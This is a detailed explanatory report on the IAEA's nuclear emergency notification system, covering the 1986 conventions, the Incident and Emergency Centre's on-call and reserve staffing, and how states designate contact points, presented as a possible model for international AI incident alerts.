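# The IAEA Incident and Emergency Centre, national contact points and ConvEx exercises, and what they offer for AI alerts

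## What the nuclear alert system is for and what it requires of states

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), an intergovernmental organisation in the United Nations system, based in Vienna, runs an alert system for nuclear and radiological emergencies, from reactor meltdowns to thefts of medical radiation sources. The system is based on two 1986 treaties and an IAEA operations manual that sets out who contacts whom, how and how fast. Its central office, the Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC), receives, checks and passes on reports at any hour. Each state tells the IAEA which offices will serve as its contact points for emergency messages, and the IAEA runs a series of drills called ConvEx (Convention Exercise) to test whether those offices answer and report in time. The system is also a possible model for international alerts about dangerous AI events, which could likewise begin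 in one country and harm people in another.

Radioactive material that escapes from a reactor travels with wind and water and can cross a border within hours. The neighbouring country may need to tell people to stay indoors, hand out iodine tablets or keep milk and vegetables off the market, and most of these measures work best before the plume arrives. But the people who know that an accident has happened, and roughly how bad it is, work at the plant or for the government that regulates it. A neighbouring government that hears only a rumour has to find the right office abroad, possibly in the middle of the night, and then decide whether the person who answers the phone speaks for the state.

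### The duty to notify

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 prompted both treaties. The IAEA's General Conference, the meeting of all its member states, adopted them at a special session that September. The first, the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), came into force a month later. It needed the consent of only three states, and Czechoslovakia, Denmark and Norway gave theirs on the day of adoption.

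Under Article 1, the treaty applies only when an accident meets three conditions. The accident must involve a facility or activity of a state that has joined the treaty, or of people or companies under that state's jurisdiction or control. Radioactive material must be escaping or likely to escape. And the release must have crossed a border, or be capable of crossing one, in a way that "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". The treaty covers a wide range of facilities and activities: any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste sites, the transport and storage of nuclear fuel, radioactive materials in farming, industry, medicine and research, and the radioactive power sources on some spacecraft.

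Under this wording, a likely release is enough to trigger the duty, so it can begin before anything has leaked. But the treaty sets no dose or quantity above which a release counts as significant. In the first hours, the government that has the accident makes that judgement, and if it would rather wait, it can persuade itself that nothing will cross the border.

Once the trigger is met, article 2 requires the state to "forthwith" notify the IAEA and the states that the accident affects or may affect. It can notify those states directly or through the IAEA. The first notice covers only the fact of the accident, its type, its time and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then provide details "promptly". Separating the two steps is sensible because a government usually knows that something has gone wrong well before it can estimate how much material has escaped, and it has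 no excuse to delay the first notice until it has the details.

The treaty gives no figure for "forthwith" either, and for more than two decades the word had no target time attached to it. The IAEA's *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* (2012) lists response time objectives for the first notification and for follow-up information among the main changes from the previous edition. In practice, "forthwith" now means within a target time set in a manual, and when that time starts depends on someone at the plant or in the national authority recognising and declaring an emergency.

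Article 5 lists the details that the state must supply, as far as it has them at the time:

- the time, exact location where appropriate, and nature of the accident;
- the facility or activity involved;
- the cause, whether assumed or established, and how the accident may develop in ways that bear on the release across borders;
- the general character of the release, including as far as practicable its quantity, composition and effective height;
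- current and forecast weather and water conditions;
- results of environmental monitoring relevant to the release across borders;
- protective measures outside the site, taken or planned;
- the predicted behaviour of the release over time.

A forecaster in a neighbouring country would need most of these items to work out where the plume is going. The accident state must add to them at appropriate intervals until the emergency ends. Recipients can use the information without restriction unless the state provides it in confidence. If an affected state asks for more, article 6 requires the accident state to respond promptly, but only "as far as is reasonably practicable".

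The IAEA acts as a relay. Under article 4, it must immediately pass a notification on to all parties to the treaty, all its member states, any other state that may be affected and the relevant international organisations. This reaches many more governments than the accident state itself has to contact. The IAEA must provide later details promptly, but only when a party, member state or relevant organisation asks for them. The article does not give it the power to inspect the accident site or overrule the state's account.

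Article 7 requires each party to tell the IAEA and the other parties which are its competent authorities and which point of contact sends and receives notifications, and to report any changes promptly. These contact points, and a counterpart inside the IAEA, must be available continuously. The IAEA keeps the list up to date and distributes it. The list also helps a government decide whether to trust a message, because it can check the sender against details that the sender's government supplied beforehand, although this check cannot show whether the message is accurate.

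### What the treaty leaves out

Under article 3, states "may" report accidents that do not meet the trigger, but they do not have to. Several governments objected to this when they joined, and the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, reproduces their statements in its entry *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Italy declared that states should have to report every accident, even one whose consequences stay within the country. India called the treaty defective because it does not oblige the nuclear weapon states to report accidents with nuclear weapons or weapon tests, even though the fallout would be just as damaging. Mauritius regretted the same omission.

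India ratified anyway because, it said, the five nuclear weapon states had given solemn assurances that they would notify all accidents. It treated these pledges as equal in validity to other international commitments. Egypt's declaration, however, described them as official statements by China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States that they were ready to notify "on a voluntary basis" accidents outside article 1 that might have radiological consequences across borders. Under either reading, notification of the most sensitive category of accident depends on promises made outside the treaty.

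Enforcement is also weak. Article 11 provides for consultation and then, if a dispute lasts more than a year, for arbitration or the International Court of Justice. But a state can opt out of both arbitration and the court when it joins, and China, France, India, Israel and Iran are among those that did. The convention sets no penalty for late notification. Governments probably report less because they fear a lawsuit than because they know that radiation monitors in other countries will eventually detect a large release.

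### Who has joined, and the companion treaty on assistance

The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency lists 136 parties to the *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*. Of these, 132 are states, including every country with a nuclear power plant in operation. The other four are the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), the Food and Agriculture Organization, the World Health Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. The newest party is Kyrgyzstan, for which the treaty took effect in October 2025. North Korea is not a party. It signed in 1986 and declared that it would apply the treaty provisionally, but Verdragenbank, the Dutch government's treaty database, records no ratification.

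The second treaty, the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* (1986), allows a state in need to ask any other party for experts or equipment, directly or through the IAEA, even if the accident began elsewhere. The state asked must decide promptly whether it can help, but it is free to decline. To save time, the IAEA runs the Response and Assistance Network (RANET), a register in which parties list in advance the specialists, equipment and materials they could send. The treaty has been in force since February 1987, and the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's entry for the *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* puts its membership at 131, again including the four organisations. Membership is still growing slowly, with Verdragenbank's entry *Convention on assistance in the case of a nuclear accident* showing that Liberia joined in 2024 and Uzbekistan and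 Kyrgyzstan in 2025.

### Obligation, expectation and encouragement

The Early Notification Convention requires reports only of accidents with a serious release across a border, which are very rare. A system limited to those reports would carry almost none. In its operations manual, the IAEA therefore covers much more and distinguishes how firmly it can ask for each kind of report.

States have obligations only under the treaties they have joined. The IAEA also expects governments to put its safety standards into their own laws and regulations, but a state that falls short of these standards does not break a treaty by doing so. The main standard is *Preparedness and Response for a Nuclear or Radiological Emergency*, which the IAEA's Board of Governors approved in March 2002 and which a revised edition replaced in 2015. States are only encouraged to report events that pose little danger but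 that other governments or the public will want to know about.

The expectation is broader than the obligation largely because the IAEA safety standards use a broader term than the treaty. The treaty's obligation depends on a transboundary release, meaning radioactive material that physically crosses a border. The standards refer to a "transnational emergency", one with actual, potential or perceived radiological significance for more than one state. A transboundary release is one example. An emergency can also qualify if a thief may have carried a dangerous source abroad, if trade or travel may break down, if foreign nationals in the accident state may need protection, or if a machine has injured patients through an equipment or software fault that hospitals elsewhere could also have. Public alarm in several countries can be enough.

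The response procedures in the IAEA manual of 2012 follow this wider view. They cover four classes of emergency at a nuclear facility, from Alert up to General Emergency, the class in which people outside the site need protection. They also cover a missing dangerous source, severe overexposure of a person, a space object falling back to Earth, and criminal acts. Another procedure covers raised radiation levels of unknown origin. It fills a gap, since article 2 requires only the state responsible for an accident to give notification, not a state that merely detects unusual radiation in its air.

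The IAEA article *From Preparedness to Resilience* (October 2024) describes an example from Japan of a report at the weakest level. A magnitude 7.6 earthquake struck Ishikawa Prefecture on 1 January 2024, and just over an hour later the IAEA received a message that it had potentially affected six nuclear power plants. Inspections found no damage to plant functions, and a second message confirmed normal operation. The treaty did not require either message, because there was no actual or likely release. Both were still useful, because they let foreign governments answer worried questions with an official statement instead of a guess.

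The manual is not legally binding. In it the IAEA describes its "expectations", offers guidance and invites all states to use the arrangements. Any legal duty to report comes from the treaty or from a state's own national law. Because the manual is not binding, the IAEA can revise it in response to new technology or experience, whereas an amendment to the convention needs a two-thirds majority of all parties and then binds only the states that accept it. States outside the treaties can also take part. In 2024 the IAEA counted users from 173 member states on its emergency platforms, about forty more than the number of states bound by the Early Notification Convention.

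### From a manual to a shared website

The treaties set out duties but did not specify what a notification should look like or which number to call. In September 1987 the IAEA's staff told the Board of Governors they intended to write a manual on this, and the first edition came out on 18 January 1989 as the Emergency Notification and Assistance Technical Operations Manual (ENATOM). New editions followed regularly from December 2000.

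The IAEA added a secure website for emergency messages in 2002 and set up the Incident and Emergency Centre, with a permanent staff for the work, in 2005. By then it was also running a second site, the Nuclear Events Web-based System, where states published severity ratings for nuclear events. In 2007 the General Conference welcomed a decision to merge the two reporting arrangements. The merged system, the Unified System for Information Exchange in Incidents and Emergencies (USIE), launched in 2011 and is the secure website that states use today.

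The manual took its present name, *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication*, with the edition of 1 June 2012. The IAEA told users to archive or destroy all copies of the previous edition by that date, a reasonable precaution because offices with different instructions might have to communicate in a crisis. According to an IAEA article, the agency shares the manual's emergency contact details only with member states and relevant international organisations, to keep the channels free for real emergencies.

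The IAEA's catalogue now labels the 2012 *Operations Manual for Incident and Emergency Communication* "Superseded". The IAEA published the next edition, dated 2019, in 2020. At 120 pages, it is nearly twice as long. Its catalogue entry had no such label in August 2025, so it is probably still in force.

### Alerts and INES ratings

News reports about nuclear accidents often give a rating on the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale (INES), which runs from 1 for an anomaly to 7 for a major accident. The rating and the alert serve different purposes, but they are easy to confuse because both now pass through the same website, and the IAEA manual has instructions for both the national officers who submit ratings and the emergency contact points.

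A rating is used to inform the public how serious an event was. National officers can settle it only once they have some understanding of the consequences, and they may change it as they learn more. Japan first rated the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011 at level 4, then at 5, and raised it to 7 a month after the tsunami. An emergency class such as General Emergency has to be declared much earlier, while the outcome is still uncertain, because it determines what people should do immediately. A neighbouring government that waited for a final rating before acting would lose the time that the notification duty is meant to provide.

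## The Incident and Emergency Centre: how it stays reachable at all hours

The Early Notification Convention requires the IAEA to have a contact point available continuously, but an office that keeps normal hours is open for only about 40 of the 168 hours in a week. The Incident and Emergency Centre (IEC) must also be able to fill seven specialist posts at any moment. Keeping all seven staffed around the clock would take 1,176 hours of work a week, the full working time of about 29 people, with nobody ill or on holiday. The IEC had 29 permanent experts in total when the IAEA described it in October 2024. If they all took shifts waiting for alerts, nobody would be left to write guidance, train national officials or run drills.

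They would also have little to do on most nights. According to the IAEA's *Prepared to Respond*, a brochure from around 2020, the centre responds to 40 events a year on average, or about one every nine days. The IAEA therefore keeps one phone line that somebody always answers, a few specialists on call, and a large reserve of trained staff it can bring in from other departments.

The IAEA has had some capacity to help in emergencies since 1959, two years after its founding, but it opened an Emergency Response Centre with a 24-hour warning point only in 2000. The present centre followed in 2005. The IAEA's *Incident and Emergency Centre* attributes this to growing use of nuclear technology and growing concern about malicious use of nuclear or radioactive material. According to an IAEA vacancy notice from June 2026, the centre belongs to the agency's nuclear safety and security department and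 answers to the Deputy Director General in charge of it.

### From the first call to a full crew

Section 2 of the operations manual describes the wider Incident and Emergency System, made up of the centre and everyone it can call on. The permanent warning point is the Security Control Centre, which belongs to the security service of the Vienna office complex the IAEA shares with other United Nations bodies. A complex of that size needs guards at night anyway, so the warning point adds little cost. The person who takes the call only has to recognise an emergency message and reach the right officer, which requires no knowledge of reactors.

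That officer is the Emergency Response Manager, who leads a group of seven on call. The IAEA's *IEC Incident and Emergency Centre*, a fact sheet from 2020, names the seven posts, and the titles largely explain the work:

- The Emergency Response Manager takes charge of the initial response and brings in the others as the event requires.
- The nuclear installation specialist works out what a report means for the reactor or other plant.
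- The radiation safety specialist deals with doses, contamination and dangerous sources.
- The nuclear security specialist handles theft, sabotage and other deliberate acts.
- The external event specialist looks at earthquakes, floods and similar hazards that may have damaged a plant.
- The public information officer prepares what the IAEA will tell the press and the public.
- The logistics support officer keeps the response supplied with working equipment, staff and travel arrangements.

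The specialists cover different fields because the possible events vary. A stolen hospital source may require the radiation and security specialists but no reactor specialist. An earthquake requires the external event specialist before anyone knows whether a plant has a problem. The earthquake in Japan on 1 January 2024 was such a case. Japan's first message reached the Emergency Response Manager shortly after nine in the morning in Vienna, on a public holiday.

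Staff at the centre do on-call duty in addition to their normal jobs. In June 2026 the IAEA was advertising a senior post there, *Emergency Preparedness Coordinator(P5)*, which required at least ten years of experience. The coordinator would spend most of the time helping states to prepare, managing safety standards and advising governments, and would also take turns as Emergency Response Manager. The person who answers at night therefore probably already knows the standards and many of the national officials, but a long emergency takes senior staff away from their other work.

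If an event is too large for the on-call officers, the centre activates the on-duty system, a reserve of trained staff from across the agency who work in shifts. A steering group of senior managers gives overall direction. This arrangement lets the on-call manager act within minutes without waiting for a meeting, and it means a duty officer does not have to settle the larger questions of a weeks-long crisis alone.

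### Normal, basic and full response

The centre works in one of three modes, depending on how many of these people it needs. In normal/ready mode, the permanent staff work during the day and the seven officers are on call. In basic response mode, the manager calls in the specialists relevant to the event, and others if needed. In full response mode, crews from the on-duty system work at the centre around the clock.

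The centre moves into full mode if a report meets criteria that the agency has set beforehand. The IAEA's example is the declaration of an emergency at a nuclear power plant. With fixed criteria, a tired officer at three in the morning does not have to weigh up whether an event justifies waking dozens of colleagues. But the criteria also make the centre dependent on what the state declares. If the plant's operator or government is slow to declare an emergency, this delays the most obvious trigger for full mode, although the manager can still start a smaller response based on other information.

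The centre's longest period in full mode was 54 days, during the Fukushima Daiichi accident of 2011. Staffing a response that long takes a large reserve. If each shift needed 25 people, a number chosen only for illustration, round-the-clock cover would take 4,200 hours a week, or about 105 people working 40 hours each. More than half of the reserve would then be away from their own departments for almost eight weeks. The centre has since gone into response mode over the wars in Ukraine and Iran, where the danger to nuclear sites lasted much longer than a typical accident.

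### Who is in the reserve, and how the IAEA trains them

The size of the reserve has changed little in recent years. The 2020 fact sheet reports about 200 certified responders from all IAEA departments. The agency trained 191 staff responders in 2021, according to *Incident and Emergency Preparedness and response*, a chapter of its annual report, and counted more than 200 staff on standby in 2024. For each permanent expert in the centre, about seven colleagues elsewhere in the agency are therefore trained to work there.

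The training consists of many short classes. In 2021 the programme had 71, averaging two hours each. This format suits people who have other jobs and need to learn one position in the response, then refresh it regularly because they rarely use it.

The centre also runs four full response exercises a year inside the IAEA, separate from the ConvEx drills with states. About 50 people take part in each, so the roughly 200 responders would each get about one exercise a year if the agency distributed the places evenly. That is enough to remember basic procedures but probably not enough to become quick at a difficult job, which is a reason to have the experienced on-call officers lead the response.

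The COVID-19 pandemic exposed a weakness in this design, which relied on bringing many people into one room. Florian Baciu, who coordinated the centre's response system, described the changes since March 2020 in *IAEA IEC developments for information sharing in nuclear or radiological emergencies* (2022). Before the pandemic, instructors had taught every class in person. The centre moved the lectures online, added reading assignments and a library of instruction videos, and kept small groups in the operations area for practice. Exercises continued in person, with masks and at least one empty workstation between responders. Baciu reported progress on letting responders use the emergency computer systems remotely. Remote access would also help if a fire or security threat closed the building, or if a specialist was travelling.

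### What the centre costs

The centre accounts for a small part of the IAEA's budget. The *Programa y Presupuesto para 2026-2027*, the Spanish edition of the agency's programme and budget, puts the operational regular budget for the whole agency at 436.1 million euros. If each of the centre's 29 permanent experts costs 150,000 to 200,000 euros a year in salary and benefits, a plausible range for international staff in Vienna, together they cost 4.4 to 5.8 million euros, or 1.0 to 1.3 per cent of that budget. This rough estimate covers only staff, not computer systems, premises or exercises.

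The estimate also leaves out the most valuable item, the 200 responders, whose salaries other departments pay. Hiring them separately for the rare occasions when the centre needs all of them would cost several times as much as the centre's own staff. The IAEA avoids this expense because it already employs reactor engineers, radiation experts and press officers for other purposes. A new body for AI alerts might not have such staff.

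A disadvantage of sharing a workforce is that the agency's general money problems also affect the centre. The IAEA's *Programme and Budget for 2026–2027* acknowledged a shortage of cash in 2023 and described the agency's position throughout 2024 as sound. But in June 2026 Director General Rafael Grossi warned that the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations unless it received significant payments soon, according to an opinion piece, nuclear-news' *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources* (2026). The piece blames late payment by the largest contributors, and says that the United States and China together account for 45 per cent of the annual budget. If the agency had to leave posts empty in any department, the reserve of emergency staff could shrink even if the centre's own budget were not cut.

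### Five roles in an emergency

The IAEA divides the centre's work in an emergency into five roles:

1. notification and the exchange of official information;
2. public information;
3. assessment of the possible consequences and prognosis of how the emergency may develop;
4. assistance to states that request it;
5. coordination of the response with other international organisations.

The exchange of official information, mainly through USIE, is the oldest of these roles and follows directly from the Early Notification Convention.

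The IAEA also needs prompt replies from states so that it can inform the public. After the January 2024 earthquake in Japan, the agency posted on social media that it was in touch with the Japanese authorities and saw no cause for concern. It could do so because Japan had reported quickly. If a state does not reply, the agency can responsibly tell the public very little, and people turn to journalists and social media users instead. In an August 2021 report to the Board of Governors on this problem, IAEA staff strongly encouraged member states to answer promptly when the agency asks about an event that worries the public, even if the event has little or no effect on safety.

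When a state requests assistance, the centre matches the request with its own resources and those that countries have registered in RANET. According to the brochure of around 2020, 33 countries had registered resources, about a quarter of the parties to the Assistance Convention. In 2021 the IAEA coordinated its first entirely virtual assistance mission, for Thailand.

### Assessment and prognosis

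The IAEA now analyses emergencies itself because of the Fukushima accident. In March 2011 the centre mostly relayed what Japan had confirmed. This information was accurate, but governments with thousands of citizens in Japan wanted to know what could happen next. In September 2011 the member states adopted an action plan directing IAEA staff to provide clear and objective information on the potential consequences of a nuclear emergency, including a prognosis of possible scenarios. In 2013 the General Conference emphasised that this role covers all nuclear and radiological emergencies, including accidents with industrial radioactive sources. The IAEA published a separate operations manual for this work in 2019.

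An assessment begins with the condition of the plant, mainly whether the chain reaction has stopped, whether the fuel is still being cooled and whether the structures around it can hold the radioactive material in. The country where the accident happened sends the safety data, and the IAEA enters them in its Reactor Assessment Tool, which presents the plant's condition in simple language and colour-coded diagrams. The IAEA already holds technical data on its member states' nuclear power plants in a database called EPRIMS, so its experts do not have to ask for a reactor's basic design during an accident.

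The centre next finds out what is happening outside the plant, using the International Radiation Monitoring Information System (IRMIS), which maps measurements supplied by states. The IAEA compares the readings with operational intervention levels, which are radiation levels that experts have calculated in advance and linked to particular protective measures. If a reading exceeds the level for evacuation, for instance, the map shows the area in the corresponding colour. These preset levels save time because officials can act on a measurement without first estimating each resident's dose.

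The World Meteorological Organization adds predictions of where the wind will carry the material. These forecasts show a plume's direction and timing fairly well even if nobody knows how much material has escaped. To forecast doses, experts also need an estimate of the amount and type of radioactive material released, which is usually the most uncertain part of the calculation.

The IAEA sends updates on the results to all countries and to the public, in language that people without training in nuclear engineering can follow. The tools themselves are open only to the IAEA's experts, designated national experts and the emergency contact points of member states. A government with its own specialists can therefore examine the situation itself instead of relying on the agency's summary. Using the tools well takes practice, and the IAEA invited its member states to a four-day workshop on using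 them in Vienna in November 2026.

This role gives the IAEA more independence than it had in 2011. The agency can draw its own conclusions and compare a government's account of a plant with radiation readings from neighbouring countries. But it still depends on the accident state for data from inside the plant, and each state still decides for itself whether to evacuate people or restrict food. If a government withheld the plant data, the agency would have to rely on radiation readings that become informative only after a release, which is late for a prognosis. IRMIS does not solve this problem. States keep ownership of the measurements they report, and the IAEA says that IRMIS is not an early warning system and does not raise an alarm when a reading deviates significantly from normal.

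### The Joint Plan with other organisations

A nuclear accident raises questions that the IAEA cannot answer alone, such as whether crops are safe to sell or where injured people can find specialised treatment. Other organisations handle these questions, with their own experts and contacts in national governments. If each gave advice without consulting the rest, a health ministry and an agriculture ministry in the same country could receive different accounts of the same accident.

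The main tool for preventing this is the *Joint Radiation Emergency Management Plan of the International Organizations*, or Joint Plan. It records a common understanding of how each organisation prepares for an emergency and what it does during one. An inter-agency committee maintains the plan. The IAEA and its partners founded the committee in September 1986, and by around 2020 it had 18 intergovernmental organisations as members. The centre is the committee's secretariat and the IAEA is the plan's main coordinator, but the IAEA cannot give the other members orders. They keep their own mandates, and the plan works because they have agreed beforehand who will do what.

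The organisations divide the work according to what each already does. The World Meteorological Organization supplies the forecasts for the centre's assessments. The World Health Organization can call on specialised medical services in its member states, for example to treat people who have unknowingly handled a radioactive source. The Food and Agriculture Organization covers food and farming. As with the staff reserve, the IAEA gets access to skills it would otherwise have to build up itself.

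### What the centre does not guarantee

The IAEA assures a prompt reply only on its emergency channels. At night, the centre relies on an on-call system that can respond only to messages that reach the warning point or the emergency platforms. An email to a staff member's ordinary address, or a message to the general information office, may wait until the next working day. An official who has dealt with the centre only by normal email could easily use the wrong channel under pressure, so states need to know the correct channels before an emergency.

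The treaty allows a state to notify others through the IAEA, but the operations manual leaves the accident state responsible for urgently warning neighbouring countries. Passing a message through Vienna takes time, since an officer has to receive, check and forward it, and an official in the neighbouring country then has to notice it. That delay matters little for a government on another continent, but for a town a few kilometres across the border from a damaged reactor, it could use up the time people have to get indoors before the plume arrives. States with plants near a border therefore need a direct line to the neighbouring country.

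## National contact points: who answers and who may speak for the state

The centre in Vienna can pass on a warning quickly, but someone in each country then has to answer the phone and know whom to wake. The Early Notification Convention requires states to name these contacts, and section 3 of the operations manual divides the job into three roles:

- The National Warning Point receives alerts at any hour and can activate the national emergency system. Each state has one.
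- A Competent Authority for domestic emergencies may issue official reports about an emergency in its own country and confirm them when others ask. A state may have several.
- The Competent Authority for emergencies abroad handles events in other countries. Each state has one.

Suppose a reactor starts to leak at three in the morning. The operator alerts the national regulator, which in this example is the Competent Authority for domestic emergencies, and the regulator reports to the IEC. The centre checks that the report came from the regulator and passes it on. In a neighbouring country, the alert reaches the National Warning Point, where a duty officer wakes the Competent Authority for emergencies abroad. Its specialists read the report, ask for any missing information and advise their own government.

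The accident state's own warning point can also receive a call from the IEC. If journalists report an explosion before the government has announced anything, the IEC has to ask whether the report is true. Checking unconfirmed reports is one of the agency's functions, according to the IAEA's *ConvEx-3 (2013) Exercise Report* (2014). The officer who takes the call has no authority to confirm or deny the explosion and has to find someone at the domestic Competent Authority who does.

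### Why receiving and speaking are separate

A warning point must be staffed through the night, as police forces, civil defence centres and the guards' desk in Vienna already are. Staff at a Competent Authority must understand reactors or radiation and have the legal power to speak for the government. They usually work at a regulator, mostly in the daytime. A state that combined the two jobs would have to either keep these specialists on duty every night or let police officers make official statements about a core meltdown.

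Separation also reduces the risk of a false official report. A mistaken confirmation could lead neighbouring governments to close schools or hand out iodine tablets. If only a few named offices may issue reports, a night officer can refer a foreign caller who presses for an answer to one of them.

A single receiver makes sense because a caller abroad has no time to learn which ministry handles reactors and which handles hospital sources. If an alert went to three offices, each could also assume that another was dealing with it. For outgoing reports, though, the best-informed office depends on the event. Lithuania, for example, has two regulators, according to HERCA's *Country Fact Sheets* (2024), a collection of short national summaries from an association of European radiation protection authorities. Users of radiation sources report emergencies to the Radiation Protection Centre, and nuclear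 plants report to the State Nuclear Power Safety Inspectorate, known as VATESI. The fact sheets list only VATESI as Competent Authority, so if a hospital loses a dangerous source, the Radiation Protection Centre presumably has to tell VATESI before Lithuania can report the loss abroad.

Naming both regulators would remove that step, but they could then contradict each other when speaking for the state. A state with several domestic authorities therefore has to decide in advance which one reports each kind of event. The case for a single authority is stronger for emergencies abroad, because a foreign accident can affect food imports, travel and citizens overseas at the same time, and the government needs one account of it.

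### When one office does everything

One office may hold all the roles if it can answer at any hour and has the authority to speak. The IAEA leaves this choice to governments. European states have made different choices, as eight examples from HERCA's fact sheets show:

| State | Power reactors in operation | National Warning Point | Competent Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | 0 | Federal Situation Centre, interior ministry | Radiation protection division, climate ministry |
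| Bulgaria | 2 | Nuclear Regulatory Agency | Nuclear Regulatory Agency |
| Cyprus | 0 | Civil defence operations centre | Radiation Inspection and Control Service |
| Ireland | 0 | National police | Environmental Protection Agency |
| Lithuania | 0 | VATESI | VATESI |
| Slovakia | 5 | Interior ministry | Nuclear Regulatory Authority |
| Sweden | 6 | Meteorological and Hydrological Institute | Radiation Safety Authority |
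| Switzerland | 4 | National Emergency Operations Centre | National Emergency Operations Centre |

The Cypriot entry dates from 2019 and the others from 2024. Five of these states separate the roles and three combine them. Estonia, Finland, Norway, Poland and the United Kingdom also list their warning point and Competent Authority under one heading.

Whether a state separates or combines the roles probably depends more on which offices already have staff at night, and whether one of them also has the necessary expertise, than on how many reactors the state has. Sweden has six reactors and separates the roles, while Lithuania has none in operation and combines them.

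Switzerland has concentrated the most power in one place. Its National Emergency Operations Centre receives foreign alerts, serves as the Competent Authority and triggers the public alarm. The Federal Council, the Swiss government, has also delegated to it the power to order urgent protective actions. The centre can therefore respond to a warning by instructing people to stay indoors, without going through another ministry. But a failure there would affect every step at once, so Switzerland needs a reliable backup more than a country with separate offices does.

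### Ireland and Sweden

Ireland has no nuclear facilities, and the nearest working nuclear power plant is more than 200 kilometres away in the United Kingdom. An alert from the IAEA goes to the police, An Garda Síochána, who must bring in the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency works out the likely consequences, measures radioactivity and advises a National Emergency Coordination Group, which decides what to do. The environment department chairs the group, whose members are officials from the main departments and other public bodies.

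For an accident abroad, most of those decisions would be about food, because contaminated food is the main way people in Ireland would be likely to receive a dose. Irish planners do not recommend evacuation, given the distance. An hour's delay between the police and the agency would be embarrassing but probably not dangerous, so Ireland can accept an extra handover more easily than a country with a plant just over its border, where the same delay could matter a great deal to nearby towns.

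If an emergency begins inside Ireland, for example with a damaged industrial source, the licence holder must immediately inform the Environmental Protection Agency and the local emergency services, and the police have no foreign alert to relay. HERCA lists no other Competent Authority for Ireland, so the agency presumably both reports on domestic emergencies and deals with foreign ones.

Sweden is more likely to have to send a report. Its six reactors, at three sites, supply 27 per cent of its electricity. About 1.6 million people live in the planning area that extends roughly 100 kilometres from the Ringhals plant on the west coast. The Swedish warning point is the national weather service, which is unusual but probably sensible, since forecasters already work at night and can quickly check the wind direction.

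In an accident at Ringhals, the operator would have to classify the event and alert the responsible authorities. The Radiation Safety Authority would then report abroad as the Competent Authority. The County Administrative Board, which represents the national government in the region, would decide whether people near the plant should stay indoors or leave, and the Radiation Safety Authority would only advise it. If Denmark asked what Sweden was doing to protect the public, the Radiation Safety Authority could speak for the state, but it would need an up-to-date answer from the county.

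### How a state names its contact points

Once a government has chosen its contact points, its foreign ministry or its permanent mission to the IAEA in Vienna submits their details on a written form. A regulator cannot add itself to the list. The form takes longer than an email from the regulator, but it shows that the government has authorised the office and makes it harder for an impostor to register a false contact point. The IEC then makes a test call. If the call succeeds, the centre adds the office to the address book that contact points use in an emergency.

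After designating a contact point, a state has to keep its details correct, but an official reorganising a department may forget that a phone number is also on a list in Vienna. Once a year, the IAEA therefore asks each state's administrator, the person who manages its contact details, whether they are still correct. This works only if the administrator is still in the job and answers. When an administrator leaves without a successor, the state loses the person responsible for noticing that other details have changed.

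States may also have contact points under other treaties. In 2025 the IAEA announced a joint training event for staff from contact points under the Early Notification and Assistance Conventions and from those under the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which aims to prevent theft and sabotage of such material. Training them together is useful because a theft can concern both groups, first as a crime and then, if the thief opens the container, as a radiation emergency.

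European Union members have another channel, the European Commission's alert system ECURIE. In Cyprus, the civil defence operations centre is the warning point for both EU and IAEA messages, and the Radiation Inspection and Control Service is the focal point for both. If one channel fails, the other can still deliver the message to the same people. But the night staff have to recognise two kinds of message, and the specialists may have to answer similar questions twice.

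### English, telephone, fax and the missions

Contact points need staff who can communicate in English, a telephone, a fax machine and an internet connection. A regulator, whose specialists read English documents daily, can meet the language requirement more easily than a police or civil defence desk that normally takes calls from local residents. The 2025 training event was also in English, so the people who most need help with the language may benefit least from it.

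A fax does not depend on a website or a password, and it leaves a printed page that the officer can hand to someone else. In November 2011, the centre faxed all competent authorities to seek more offers from countries to host the IAEA's next large exercise. A fax machine in an empty room can print an alert that nobody reads until morning, so a state needs the machine beside the night desk and a telephone call to tell the officer to look at it.

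If the IEC cannot reach a state's warning point, or the state has not named one, it can try the state's permanent mission. The diplomats there know which ministry to call and can persuade a reluctant office that the message is genuine. But the mission is a slow substitute for a duty officer. It usually closes at night, and when it opens at nine in the morning in Vienna, government offices in the Pacific islands have already shut for the day. Some small states, which are among the most likely to have trouble keeping a warning point staffed, have no mission in Vienna.

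### How many states take part

The IAEA's emergency platforms have more than 1,500 users from 173 member states and 21 international organisations, according to an article carried by Energy Jobline (2026). That is an average of about eight users per state or organisation. Many of these states have no obligation under the Early Notification Convention to name contact points.

The IAEA has about 180 members, so only a few have no users. But a state can have a user without having a working warning point. A scientist may log in to the website during the day in a country where no office would answer a call from Vienna at night. The IAEA could therefore probably reach fewer than 173 states reliably at any hour.

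Every country with an operating nuclear power plant has joined the convention, so most states without a contact point are probably small or poor countries with no nuclear industry. The main exception among states outside the treaty is North Korea, which has reactors, has tested nuclear weapons and left the IAEA in 1994. A country without reactors will rarely have a large accident to report, so the lack of a contact point there is a greater risk to the country itself than to its neighbours. It may not hear about a plume or a contaminated food shipment in time. Its hospitals and scrapyards may also contain dangerous radioactive sources, which could be stolen and taken across a border.

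Attendance at meetings gives a rough idea of how many governments are active. The competent authorities meet every two years to review how the two conventions work in practice, according to the IAEA's *Experts Assess Implementation of International Conventions on Nuclear Emergency Response*. The IAEA counted 268 participants from 113 countries and seven international organisations at the 12th meeting. That is about two-thirds of the number of countries with users on the platforms. Some of the absent governments may have good contact points but small travel budgets. Still, officials who have met their foreign counterparts will probably find a difficult phone call easier, especially when one of them has to admit not knowing something.

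### How the arrangement fails

The simplest failure is that the IAEA has the wrong phone number for a warning point. Suppose, for illustration, that each warning point changes its number once every five years and that nobody tells the IAEA until the next yearly check. The listed number would be wrong for an average of six months after each change, or a tenth of the time. Among 170 states, about 17 warning points would be unreachable on their listed number at any time. Real offices may do much better, particularly if they forward calls from the old number, but a yearly check alone could leave wrong numbers on the list for months.

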